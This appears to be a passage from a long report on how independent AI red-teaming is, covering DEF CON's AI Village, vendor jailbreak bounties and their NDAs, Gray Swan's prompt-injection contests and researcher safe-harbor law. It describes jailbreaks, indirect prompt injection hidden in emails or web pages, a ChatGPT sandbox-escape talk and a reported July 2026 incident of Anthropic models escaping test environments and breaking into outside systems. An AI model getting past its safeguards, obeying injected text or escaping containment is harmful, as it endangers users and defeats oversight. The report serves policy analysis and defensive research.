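These are good arguments for holding the events, but they do not show that the events were independent, because thousands of people can test a product under rules that prevent them from naming it. According to *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024), Humane Intelligence's researchers were modest about the results and said public red teaming could not replace other safety measures.

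### The AI Village in August 2026

By DEF CON 34, in August 2026, the village had moved away from testing vendors' models in a contest. In its main competition, HalCTF, contestants built AI agents (programs that use a model to act on their own) to attack practice targets. The rules in AI Village's *HalCTF Player Preview* limited agents to open-source models or models the organisers provided, gave a bonus for using smaller models, and barred contestants from connecting to an outside company's model. An AI vendor therefore could not easily influence the contest by offering or withholding access, but the contest also revealed little about whether vendors' products were safe.

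Individual speakers instead presented attacks on the vendors' products. The AI Village programme included a DEF CON talk by Simcha Kosman on breaking into the sandbox meant to contain ChatGPT, and one by Tobias Diehl on using Microsoft's Copilot for influence operations. Both titles named the product, whereas the organisers of the 2023 challenge had agreed not to name products. Shea-Blymyer also returned with two posters. Finding a flaw in OLMo evidently did not damage his standing with the village, although he had found it in exactly the way the organisers wanted.

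AI companies were prominent at the same event. Three of the four people listed for the keynote panel, on the right rules for attackers and defenders, worked for Anthropic or Google. One of the Google employees was Emanuel Gawrieh, the village's co-chair. The fourth panelist was Bruce Schneier, a security expert who has often criticised large technology companies. Anthropic also had a session on how it tries to help defenders without helping attackers. The companies have a direct interest in this debate because they decide which security tasks their models will refuse.

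Google employees also help lead the AI Village, a more lasting role than a place on a panel. The village's leadership page listed 11 people in 2026, three of them Google employees. An earlier list, AI Village's *Leadership Team*, had two Google employees out of four, so Google's share had fallen, although Gawrieh, one of the three, had since become co-chair. Another, Ravin Kumar, helped write the report on the 2023 challenge, in which Google's model was a target.

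None of this shows that Google directs the village. Many people who understand AI security work for AI companies, and they may volunteer because they care about the subject. Cattell thought the 2023 negotiations had been harder because the village had few members at the vendors. But the connections that help a village get access could also make its leaders reluctant to embarrass an employer. The programme doesn't show whether they are reluctant. No talk title announced an attack on a Google or Anthropic product, but only a couple named any vendor's product as the target, and several talks about attacks did not identify their target in the title.

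It is even harder to tell who paid. In 2025 the only sponsor on the village's home page was Reality Defender, which sells software for detecting deepfakes. Before the 2026 event, AI Village's *Sponsors* named no current sponsor and said the information was "being finalized". No later list is known. The village negotiates directly with each sponsor and offers publicity in return for money, which can go towards its red-teaming events. Outsiders can therefore see that Google employs some of the village's leaders, but they can't tell whether Google or any other AI vendor helped fund its work in 2026.

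## What do AI companies' own bounties and testing programmes let participants say?

The AI Village's main contest no longer tests vendors' models, but vendors pay outsiders to attack those models all year round. OpenAI and Anthropic each run a bounty for jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon, and neither lets participants describe their findings without permission. Publishing a working jailbreak of this kind is dangerous, but that does not justify all the secrecy in the contracts. Some of the best evidence for this is in results that Anthropic itself has published.

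### OpenAI's biology bounties

In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks by itself. The jailbreak had to be a single prompt that would get the model to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. Under OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), participants had to be invited or have an application accepted, and a non-disclosure agreement covered "all prompts, completions [the model's answers], findings, and communications".

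OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated the clause in September, as did its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) the following April, when the number of questions fell to five. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top prize to $50,000. Participants still sign an NDA. The announcement does not specify what the NDA covers, but nothing in it suggests that OpenAI has loosened the terms.

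The clause covers much more than the jailbreak. If OpenAI told a participant that her jailbreak did not count, she could not publish the message or use her results to show why she disagreed. She also could not say that her testing had convinced her that the questions measured the danger poorly. OpenAI also chooses the model, the participants and the questions, and decides who has won. None of its four announcements promised to publish how many people took part or whether anyone succeeded.

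OpenAI asks people who report ordinary security flaws to keep the details private while it works on a fix. This is less secrecy than its NDA requires, yet OpenAI offers more money for these flaws. It raised its top security reward to nearly $172,000 in November, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026). Top rewards are a poor guide to what most people earn, but OpenAI is evidently not paying more for greater secrecy. Researchers cannot avoid the NDA by submitting a jailbreak to the public safety bounty that OpenAI opened in March, because OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from it and left biological risks to its private campaigns.

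### Anthropic's bounty

Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that gets past its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen what people ask its model Claude and what Claude answers. As of May 2026, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* let participants reveal that the programme existed and that Anthropic had selected them, which is slightly more open than an ordinary private bounty.

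Participants needed permission to reveal almost anything else, including jailbreaks that Anthropic had already fixed, the test questions, details of the filters and the names of other participants. A researcher could therefore list the bounty on her CV but could not say without permission whether she had jailbroken the system.

Anthropic could use, share or publish everything participants submitted, for as long as it liked. It also judged entries at its "sole criteria and discretion". If Anthropic and a participant disagreed about how serious a jailbreak was, only Anthropic could publish the evidence.

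The programme grew out of smaller rounds. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for jailbreaks of a safety system it had not yet released. The following May, Anthropic (2025) offered $25,000 and said the round was invitation-only so that it could respond to reports promptly. That is a sensible reason to limit the number of participants, but not to limit what they can say afterwards.

### Challenges that anyone could enter

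Anthropic used a much more open format in February 2025. It put a version of Claude with the new filters online for a week and invited the public to break it. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people tried, spending about 3,700 hours in total. A chart on the same page gives 339 as the number who passed the first question, so the count may leave out people who did not.

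Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four entrants later did, and Anthropic ruled that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. The company had promised $30,000 in prizes but paid the four $55,000 in total, and it published their names. It also described the successful methods in general terms and admitted that mistakes by its automated grader had affected the outcome of 0.26% of submissions.

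This was an unusually full account of a vendor's own failure. But Anthropic made the rules, judged the entries and decided what to publish, and the system was a demonstration, not a product customers relied on. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* quoted one winner, Salia Asanova. Her comment was favourable, which is to be expected in an article by the platform that helped run the challenge.

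OpenAI went further in August 2025 with a contest offering $500,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The target was gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights anyone can download. Judges came from OpenAI and other AI companies. OpenAI promised to publish a report and an open set of tests based on the findings the judges confirmed.

Entrants could repeat a rejected test on their own computers, as with OLMo at DEF CON. An NDA would have achieved little, because people who hadn't signed it could have found the same flaws. OpenAI kept its biology bounties for closed models private.

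### Gray Swan's sponsored contests

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests models for AI developers, runs public contests that several vendors sponsor together. In spring 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind co-sponsored one with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules, and more than 62,000 succeeded. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), software made the first ruling on each entry, and government experts could hear appeals. Contestants could therefore challenge a decision without persuading the vendor.

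A later contest tested whether attackers could hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents read, such as emails or web pages. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) published the attack success rate for each of 13 named models. Attacks worked 0.5% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers of the 2023 DEF CON challenge had agreed to hide this kind of comparison.

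Anthropic's model did best in the contest and Google's did worst. Three of the paper's authors worked for Anthropic and none worked for Google. It would have been hard to rig the ranking, because the contest hid the models' names from participants and, in 39 of the 41 scenarios, software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta also helped to design the scenarios, which is a better reason for caution because it gave them some influence over which weaknesses the contest would expose.

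Most of the attacks stayed private. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on open models, while the British and American government institutes received everything. The public could see how often each product failed, and got the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. None of those 95 attacks had worked on a closed model.

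Vendors have continued to fund Gray Swan's contests. Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026) reports that the company launched one in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) confirms that its model was taking part. Kahn also reports that Gray Swan runs private contests for AI developers, sometimes on models without safeguards, and that participants in those contests sign NDAs.

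| Programme | Who holds or may use the data | What the public was promised or given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounties, 2025–26 | The announcements do not say who owns it, but the NDA covers all of it | The terms and prizes, with no promise of results |
| Anthropic's model-safety bounty, May 2026 terms | Anthropic may use and publish everything submitted | Whatever Anthropic chooses to publish |
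| Anthropic's public challenge, February 2025 | Ownership is not stated, but Anthropic analysed the conversations | Number of successes, general methods, winners' names and grading errors |
| OpenAI's Kaggle challenge, August 2025 | Entrants could keep full records of tests on their own computers | A promised report and open set of tests |
| Gray Swan's contest on hijacked agents | Companies got attacks on their own and open models, and two governments got everything | Success rates by named model, testing software and 95 attacks |

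It is less clear who owns the Gray Swan data than how it is distributed. Under Gray Swan's *Terms of Service* (2024), users keep the rights to what they type and own the model's replies, but the company may use both to improve its services. These terms are general, and a contest's own rules could add restrictions.

### Why a jailbreak may need to stay secret

The argument for secrecy is stronger for biological weapons than for most software flaws. Exploiting a published router flaw usually takes some skill, but a universal jailbreak may be a piece of text that anyone can paste into a chatbot. If the model is capable enough, that person could get detailed help with a weapon that might kill a great many people. Even a small chance of this outweighs a researcher's interest in publishing the prompt, which nobody can take back once it has spread online.

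Jailbreaks are also hard to fix permanently. A filter trained to recognise one version can miss another with different wording. The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so a fix by one company does not make publication safe for the rest. CERT/CC warned of two jailbreaks that worked, with almost identical wording, on products from several vendors.

This makes Anthropic's rule about resolved jailbreaks easier to defend. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) describes a security researcher's claim that one of those two jailbreaks, Inception, still worked on Claude after Anthropic had marked it as resolved. This is one person's account, but if he is right, publishing a "resolved" jailbreak could still help attackers, and a vendor could be wrong about its own fix. A bounty participant who noticed such a mistake would need the vendor's permission to tell anyone else.

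Transluce, which evaluates AI systems independently and has no product to protect, accepts part of the case for secrecy. It treats universal jailbreaks much like serious security flaws and tells the developer before the public. But its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* also aims to preserve Transluce's freedom to publish, and puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice, for example, does not become much more dangerous when people hear about it.

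### How far the danger reaches

The danger comes mainly from the jailbreak and the answers it produces, so safety is a poor reason to hide how many attacks succeeded. Anthropic has published such figures twice. Before the public challenge, it reported that 183 active participants in its private bounty had spent over 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

Participant numbers matter because "nobody broke it" can be weak evidence. In the public challenge, one entrant out of 339 found a universal jailbreak. If each of the 183 participants in the earlier private bounty had the same 1-in-339 chance, the probability that all of them would fail is (338/339)^183, or about 58%. So even if the earlier system was just as easy to break, it was more likely than not that nobody in the private bounty would find a universal jailbreak. This comparison is rough because the filters, questions and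 participants were all different, but nobody could make it without the number of participants.

A vendor could object that attackers can use published success rates to find out which company's model is weakest. That risk is real, though attackers can also find out by trying several models. The sponsors of Gray Swan's contests accepted it when they allowed rates for named models, although those rates were for hijacked agents, not biological weapons. For biology, a company could fix the worst problems before publishing its figures.

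Deciding when to announce that a model has failed is harder. If a company discloses a universal jailbreak that it cannot yet fix, it encourages others to look for the same thing, which justifies a delay, perhaps a long one. But if the company says nothing for as long as the problem lasts, customers and governments may go on trusting a safeguard that it knows does not work. A company can announce a failure without publishing a ready-made prompt, as CERT/CC did when its warning named ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot among the affected products.

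A participant in Anthropic's bounty could not reveal how long a jailbreak she had found took to fix, or how well the fix worked. Once a fix is in place, the time it took is of little use to an attacker, but customers can learn a lot about the vendor from it. The public did learn both facts about a jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5. In June 2026 the US government, having learned of the jailbreak, ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5. Anthropic complied on 12 June by cutting off all its customers. By 1 July, less than three weeks later, the models were back with a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

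Secrecy made that dispute worse, and this time it hurt the vendor. The government did not publish its evidence, and Anthropic said it had at first received only a verbal account. Willison's *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”* collects comments from Katie Moussouris, the former HackerOne policy chief, whom Anthropic had asked to assess the government's report. She said Fable had refused to review code for security flaws but had complied when asked to "fix this code", which she regarded as ordinary defensive work. She also said Anthropic was not paying her, but it had chosen her to see the report, and other experts had to rely on her description.

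### The Sora testers' protest

Some testers have objected both to limits on what they can share and to being used as publicity. In November 2024, a group of artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's then unreleased video generator, published a web page that let anyone use it. Their open letter said that about 300 artists were testing the product and giving feedback without pay, and that the programme served mostly to make OpenAI look good. They also objected to needing OpenAI's approval before sharing any video they made.

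OpenAI shut the page down after about three hours and, according to the protesters, suspended access for every artist in the programme. It replied that participation was voluntary and feedback was optional. This was a fair answer to the complaint about unpaid work, since the artists had agreed to the arrangement and could leave, but a weaker one to the complaint about approval. If OpenAI could block any video, the public would see a selection that suited OpenAI and couldn't know how often Sora produced something bad.

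The artists lost their access because of their protest, a risk that bounty hunters also face if they speak out. However, the artists were not looking for security flaws, and giving strangers access to an unreleased product is different from publishing a criticism of it. OpenAI suspended access for everyone, which gave the other testers a reason to resent the protesters, whether or not OpenAI intended this.

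### Why Anthropic changed the Glasswing rules

Anthropic relaxed one programme's terms under pressure. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 large companies and other organisations access to Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. An NDA initially stopped partners from sharing their findings outside the programme. If a bank used Mythos to find a flaw in software that other banks also used, it could not freely warn them.

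In May, according to Quartz, Anthropic began letting partners say that they belonged to Glasswing and share findings, tools and code with regulators, other companies or the public, as long as they followed coordinated disclosure norms.

The change became public on the day Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, released a letter asking for it, but Anthropic had begun telling partners in the days before. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports that Gottheimer urged OpenAI to do the same in its own programme for vetted security researchers. Anthropic said the partners had wanted confidentiality, partly because they feared that attackers would target them. This is believable, since companies have reasons not to advertise flaws in their own systems, and it means the original secrecy may have served the participants as much as the vendor.

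The reversal is weak evidence that Anthropic will let people publicise its own failures, because the findings concerned flaws in other software. They also made Mythos look impressive. Mozilla, for instance, credited it with finding 271 flaws in Firefox. Publishing a bounty participant's jailbreak of Claude, however, makes Anthropic's product look worse, and the bounty terms in force that month still barred participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without consent.

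Anthropic has since decided that from January 2027 it will normally give other companies 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes serious flaws that Claude finds in their software, according to Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide*. But Anthropic's May bounty terms set no date after which a participant could publish anything about a jailbreak of Claude. A longer deadline would be reasonable for jailbreaks because they are harder to repair than most software flaws, and the prompt for a working biological jailbreak might never be safe to release. But these reasons don't explain why a participant should need permission, years later, to say that she found one.

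## Would a safe harbor let researchers test AI systems without the vendor's favour?

A researcher who won't sign an AI company's NDA can still attack its model from an ordinary account. In the United States, she then risks a lawsuit, possibly a prosecution, and the loss of her account. Since 2024, researchers have asked AI companies for a safe harbor covering this work. A safe harbor would make a lawsuit less likely, but the companies that offer one have mostly kept the power to decide who deserves it.

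### What an uninvited tester risks

The main US computer-crime law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It forbids accessing a computer without authorization or going beyond the access one has. Companies can sue under it, and prosecutors can bring charges.

It is unclear whether someone who jailbreaks a chatbot from her own account violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money had not violated the CFAA, because he had valid access to the database. By the same reasoning, a researcher who logs in and types a forbidden question breaks the company's rules without entering a computer closed to her. But the Court did not decide whether a contract alone can make part of a computer off limits, and a company could argue that its safety filter was a barrier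 that she bypassed.

A researcher's legal position is weaker once the company has told her to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. A researcher who opened a second account after such a letter could face the same claim.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy defines good faith much as HackerOne does, and covers only testing for security flaws. It protects much of what researchers do at hacking contests but less of AI research, because a chatbot that gives bad medical advice or insults a minority does not have a security flaw in the usual sense. Companies can still sue researchers, and the department can change the policy.

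The second law is Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Software counts as a copyrighted work, so a researcher can break this law without copying anything. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, decides on exemptions. One exemption allowed the Voting Village to examine voting machines.

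The third risk is breach of contract. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited many of the methods researchers use to find flaws, including jailbreaks. A company could sue a researcher for breaking these terms, but it would probably struggle to show that a careful researcher had cost it much money.

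It is far easier for the company to close her account, and she also loses any other research that depends on the model. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but named only one case, to protect the other researchers. In that case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist, without warning or explanation, while he was showing that its image generator could reproduce copyrighted pictures. Suspensions without refunds can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and a company can also block her credit card and email address.

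The paper gives no example of an AI company suing a safety researcher. The closest case is a copyright lawsuit by *The New York Times*, in which OpenAI alleged in its defence that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI was responding to a wealthy opponent that had sued first, so this is weak evidence of how it would treat an academic. Most researchers are probably more likely to lose their accounts than to be sued.

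### The 2024 proposal

The paper, which has 23 authors, came out in March 2024 with an open letter to AI companies. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed the letter, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025).

Their evidence that company rules discourage research came from their own experience and informal discussions with colleagues. Some researchers waited to see what happened to others before starting similar work. Some tested milder attacks than they could have, for example by studying text when images would have been more shocking. Others shared their most sensitive findings only with friends, because they did not know what they could safely publish.

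We can't tell from this evidence how common such caution is. The authors were arguing for a policy change, and they acknowledged that their sample left out people who had never started because they lacked access or feared legal trouble. That omission probably made the problem look smaller. But they also found that OpenAI was often lax about enforcing its rules, so some researchers may have been more afraid than they needed to be.

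Under the proposal, companies would promise not to sue researchers over good-faith research (the legal safe harbor) or suspend their accounts for it (the technical safe harbor). Both promises would cover research into any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids, including hate speech and false information as well as security flaws.

The most important condition was that a company should not have sole discretion over what counts as good faith. If it accused a researcher of misconduct, she could defend her actions in court.

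In return, researchers would have to obey the law, protect users' privacy, avoid harming anyone or disrupting the service, and report flaws responsibly. The last duty could undermine the proposal. The paper refers to "well-established" disclosure practices, but the authors' summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, says researchers must follow the companies' own disclosure policies. If a company's policy forbids publication without its consent, researchers would have to let the company decide what they publish or lose their protection.

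A company's promise also can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, and some tests would be crimes no matter who permitted them. In some places, for example, it is illegal to generate certain sexual images, even to show that a model will produce them. The authors wanted governments to provide guidance or protection for this work.

### Why an access programme is not enough

AI companies already give selected researchers free credits, early access or permission to attack their models. Longpre and colleagues welcomed these programmes but thought them a poor substitute for a general safe harbor, because the company chooses who gets in. Applicants often heard nothing, even when the company had rejected them, and researchers had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. That impression doesn't prove favouritism. Longpre and colleagues accepted that the companies might just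 have too many applications and too few staff, but a rejected critic can't find out which explanation is right.

For the technical safe harbor, the paper suggested that universities, nonprofits or a government research programme could approve researchers. Each organisation would receive its own access keys and take responsibility for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan had already acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. The obvious weakness, which the paper acknowledged, is that a company might choose only friendly partners.

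The authors wanted any company that would not share the decision to at least publish its criteria, give reasons for suspending a researcher and allow an appeal, ideally to independent reviewers. They found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they examined: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

Company-controlled access has since become more important, particularly for cyberattack research. In September 2026 OpenAI restricted the strongest cybersecurity features of its Astra model to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The same week, Google released a cybersecurity model only to "trusted defenders". disclose.io complained in *Policy Pulse* (2026) that neither company had published its admission criteria and that such lists shut out independent researchers.

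OpenAI seems to be aware of the objection. When it expanded its access programme in April, its researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). Individuals can apply, which makes the programme more open than one limited to large companies, but OpenAI still decides which applicants pass.

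### Could attackers pass as researchers?

The companies mainly worry that people will misuse their models and call it research. Attackers and researchers often ask a model for the same things, and anyone can claim to be a researcher. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that a hacker used AI agents, some of them running on Anthropic's Claude Code, to break into more than 100 business websites in 2026. If a company had to leave an account open whenever its owner mentioned a safety study, such a hacker would mention one to keep access.

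Longpre and colleagues replied that their safe harbors would protect only people who had followed the rules, and that a court or reviewer could check this afterwards. A thief who claimed to be a researcher would still be liable for the theft. This answers the concern about lawsuits well, because a company loses little by finding out what someone did before it sues.

Waiting for proof of misuse works less well when the decision is whether to suspend an account, because an attacker may finish the job in the meantime, and no later punishment would be adequate for a biological weapon. The safe harbor proposal addresses this difficulty by suggesting that researchers be approved in advance or that suspensions be reviewed quickly. A reasonable compromise might be to let the company suspend an account immediately when the possible harm is severe, but require it to explain the decision to an outside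 reviewer within a few days. For less dangerous tests, such as whether a chatbot gives worse advice to women, the company could leave the account open until the reviewer had decided.

A vendor may also have good safety reasons to withdraw access from testers who have done nothing wrong. After several Anthropic models escaped from test environments in July 2026 and broke into other organisations' systems, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models for several weeks. According to *Policy Pulse*, it also stopped its own internal cyber tests. But the pause left regulators and customers with less independent evidence about the models when they had most reason to want it.

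### What the Copyright Office decided

The first official response to researchers' legal worries came in October 2024, when the Librarian of Congress rejected a request to exempt research on AI trustworthiness from Section 1201. The Copyright Office's reasons still helped researchers, because it concluded that three common techniques did not by themselves violate the section: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how quickly a user can send requests.

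The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington group whose Hacking Policy Council had asked for this clarification, presented it as a success. The clarification gives a researcher a good reply if a company threatens her under Section 1201 over a jailbreak, but it is less secure than an exemption. A researcher who breaks encryption to find out whether a system is biased may still violate Section 1201, because the existing exemption is for security research.

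The clarification also doesn't affect the CFAA or contracts. In the Copyright Office's view, a banned researcher may open a new account without breaking copyright law, but the company could still close that account or argue that she had no authorization to return.

The next round of exemptions was under way in 2026. Four petitions to renew the exemption for good-faith security research came from the researchers Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin, the vehicle suppliers' association MEMA, the researcher Michael Specter, and the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Comments were due by 28 September. *Policy Pulse* reported in early September that nobody had filed an objection and that renewal was likely. A renewal would keep the existing exemption but can't extend it to research on biased or false answers.

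### Which AI companies have adopted HackerOne's safe harbor?

HackerOne's January 2026 safe harbor for AI research partly resembles the legal half of the 2024 proposal. According to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026), a company that adopts it agrees not to sue a researcher over authorized work and to support her if someone else does. That support could be valuable because AI products often contain other companies' software. The adopting company also relaxes some of its terms of service, but it may not be promising to keep her account open.

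It is hard to tell which AI companies have adopted the AI safe harbor. SiliconANGLE named none at the launch, and there is no known public list of AI developers that have adopted it. In May 2026, the safe harbor field was empty in HackerOne's records for both Anthropic's security bounty and an older reporting programme that Anthropic had just closed, but this does not settle whether Anthropic has adopted it.

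An empty field does not mean that Anthropic refused. The field for HackerOne's general safe harbor was also blank in the bounty's record, even though the bounty's policy promised not to sue good-faith researchers. The older programme made almost the same promise and was marked as having the general safe harbor. Anthropic may have dropped HackerOne's version when it merged the programmes, or nobody may have filled in the field. The records show only that Anthropic had not marked either programme as covered by the AI safe harbor by that date.

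Anthropic's written terms are more informative. They covered flaws in its computer systems and code, and they compare with the 2024 proposal as follows.

| Question | The 2024 proposal | Anthropic's security bounty, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cover jailbreaks and harmful answers? | Yes | No, although researchers may report them by email |
| Will the company sue? | Not over good-faith research | Not over good-faith research within the policy |
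| Will it leave the account open? | Yes, with outside approval or an appeal | The terms make no such promise |
| Who decides what is good faith? | Not the company alone | Anthropic, at its "final and sole discretion" |
| When can the researcher publish? | After following established disclosure practice | After Anthropic confirms in writing, with no deadline |

Longpre and colleagues criticised the sole-discretion clause in 2024, when Meta and Anthropic both used it. Anthropic still used it two years later, but softened it by presuming good faith if a researcher followed the rules. In the same terms, the company also expressed support for researchers' right to publish.

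After reading a draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to cover research on "model vulnerability" and academic research on model safety. The authors thought the wording was still ambiguous, but the change shows that public criticism can improve a company's promise. Stanford HAI repeated in February 2025 that none of the seven companies in the paper offered comprehensive protection.

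### Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about good faith

A dispute in October 2026 shows how much can depend on who judges good faith. Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools to companies and the US government, used AI agents to get into Anthropic's internal systems under Anthropic's bug bounty. According to Anthropic, the agents first tried for several days to break into its own software and failed. *The Washington Post*, citing a draft of Cathedral's report, said they then found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours.

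The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held some customer contact details. It said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, the company's source code or its model weights.

Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the bounty's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. It also said Cathedral had exaggerated what the intrusion meant for national security. Cathedral said in its defence that it had followed good research practice and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, according to ifeng's *Cathedral, an AI Startup Founded by Ex-DOGE Members, Says It Breached Anthropic Within 12 Hours* (2026).

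Both companies had an interest in how the incident was presented. Cathedral had raised $160 million and could use a famous victim to advertise its product. Yildirim noted that one of its founders, Gavin Kliger, had been the Pentagon's chief data officer and was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic stood to benefit if the breach looked small. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the coding company Cognition, reviewed the report for the *Post*. He thought Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

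His review supports the finding but does not settle whether Cathedral behaved properly. The May terms allowed a researcher to go only as far as necessary to prove a flaw, and required her to report any data she came across. A tester can hardly prove that salary records are exposed without seeing at least one. But if Cathedral hid some of its activity, as Anthropic alleged, it broke a sensible rule, because a company can't judge the damage from a breach without knowing what the intruder did.

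To decide who was right, an outsider would need the agents' logs and Cathedral's full report to Anthropic. The May terms did not provide for an outsider, so Anthropic, which Cathedral had just embarrassed, would decide whether Cathedral had earned its protection. A startup with $160 million can probably afford to challenge that decision, but a graduate student who had made the same discovery might accept it even if she thought it was wrong.

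Cathedral also got in through software that other companies had made, and Anthropic could not promise on their behalf that they wouldn't sue.

### Five researchers lose their access

In August 2026, five researchers told TechCrunch that OpenAI had removed them from its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which lets approved users do security work that its models would otherwise refuse. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* summarises the report. OpenAI told one of the researchers that "this was an issue on our end" and asked those affected to verify their identities again.

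OpenAI's explanation is plausible. The five are not known to have criticised the company, and a fault in an identity check could easily affect several people at once. OpenAI paused some model training over security concerns the same week, but SentiSense found no evidence that the two decisions were connected.

Even an honest mistake by a vendor can shut a researcher out if she has no right to get her access back. An OpenAI help page describes such a mistake but doesn't date it, so it may concern a different incident. OpenAI apologised for a fault in its verification process, after which it had removed some users' access. It told them to reapply under its current requirements and warned that approval was not guaranteed. Its support staff could not overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

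The requirements had become stricter. By 1 October 2026, individual users needed a paid plan and a physical security key to stay in the programme. These precautions are reasonable for a tool that can help people break into computers, and most professionals can afford them. But a researcher who had joined under the old rules and lost her place through OpenAI's error would have to meet the new ones.

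Secret checks would also make a reprisal hard to detect. If OpenAI ever removed a critic on purpose, she might receive the same message as someone who had failed an identity check, and she would have no evidence to show a journalist. The technical safe harbor that the 2024 paper proposed would help, because OpenAI would have to give a reason that an independent reviewer could check. It would also help OpenAI, since the reviewer could confirm that a mistaken removal was not a reprisal.

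### What a voluntary promise is worth

A voluntary safe harbor is still worth having. Liability under the CFAA depends on authorization, so a company that has published its permission would struggle to convince a court that a researcher who followed its terms was unauthorized. University lawyers may also approve projects they would otherwise have stopped. Researchers who are happy to cooperate with a vendor may need no other protection.

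The safe harbor is much less useful to a researcher who disagrees with the vendor, because she could lose the legal protection if she publishes without approval, as on Intigriti. If Anthropic had neither fixed a serious flaw nor agreed to publication after a year, and she then published a careful warning, the company could decide that its promise no longer covered her. A court might not let a company use its discretion dishonestly, but she would have to risk a lawsuit to find out.

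The power to withdraw the promise matters most for long projects. Anthropic could change its policy at any time, although flaws already reported would stay under the old terms. This is fair to someone who reports a single bug but does little for someone who wants to test every new version of a model for three years, because the company could end her protection, or her account, after the first critical paper. She would then be like the two critical teams in the invented Halden contest, who could say what they liked but never saw the next product.

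A law would be harder for a vendor to withdraw. In Britain, several members of the House of Lords proposed in 2026 that the government report on whether good-faith security researchers need a legal defence against computer-crime charges. The committee had not reached the proposal by 3 September. Such a defence would protect researchers from prosecution even if a vendor disliked them, but an AI company could still refuse to give them an account.

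## Do pay, careers and reputation soften researchers' criticism?

A researcher with full legal protection and a guaranteed account would still have to earn a living. She might work for a company that sells services to the vendor, hope for a job there, or depend on bounties and invitations to paid events. These arrangements can discourage criticism without explicitly banning it, because she can work out for herself what she might lose by angering the vendor. Medical research provides good evidence that sponsors' money affects what researchers report. In security, the evidence comes mostly from individual disputes, and the people involved usually disagree about what happened.

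### How hackers became employees

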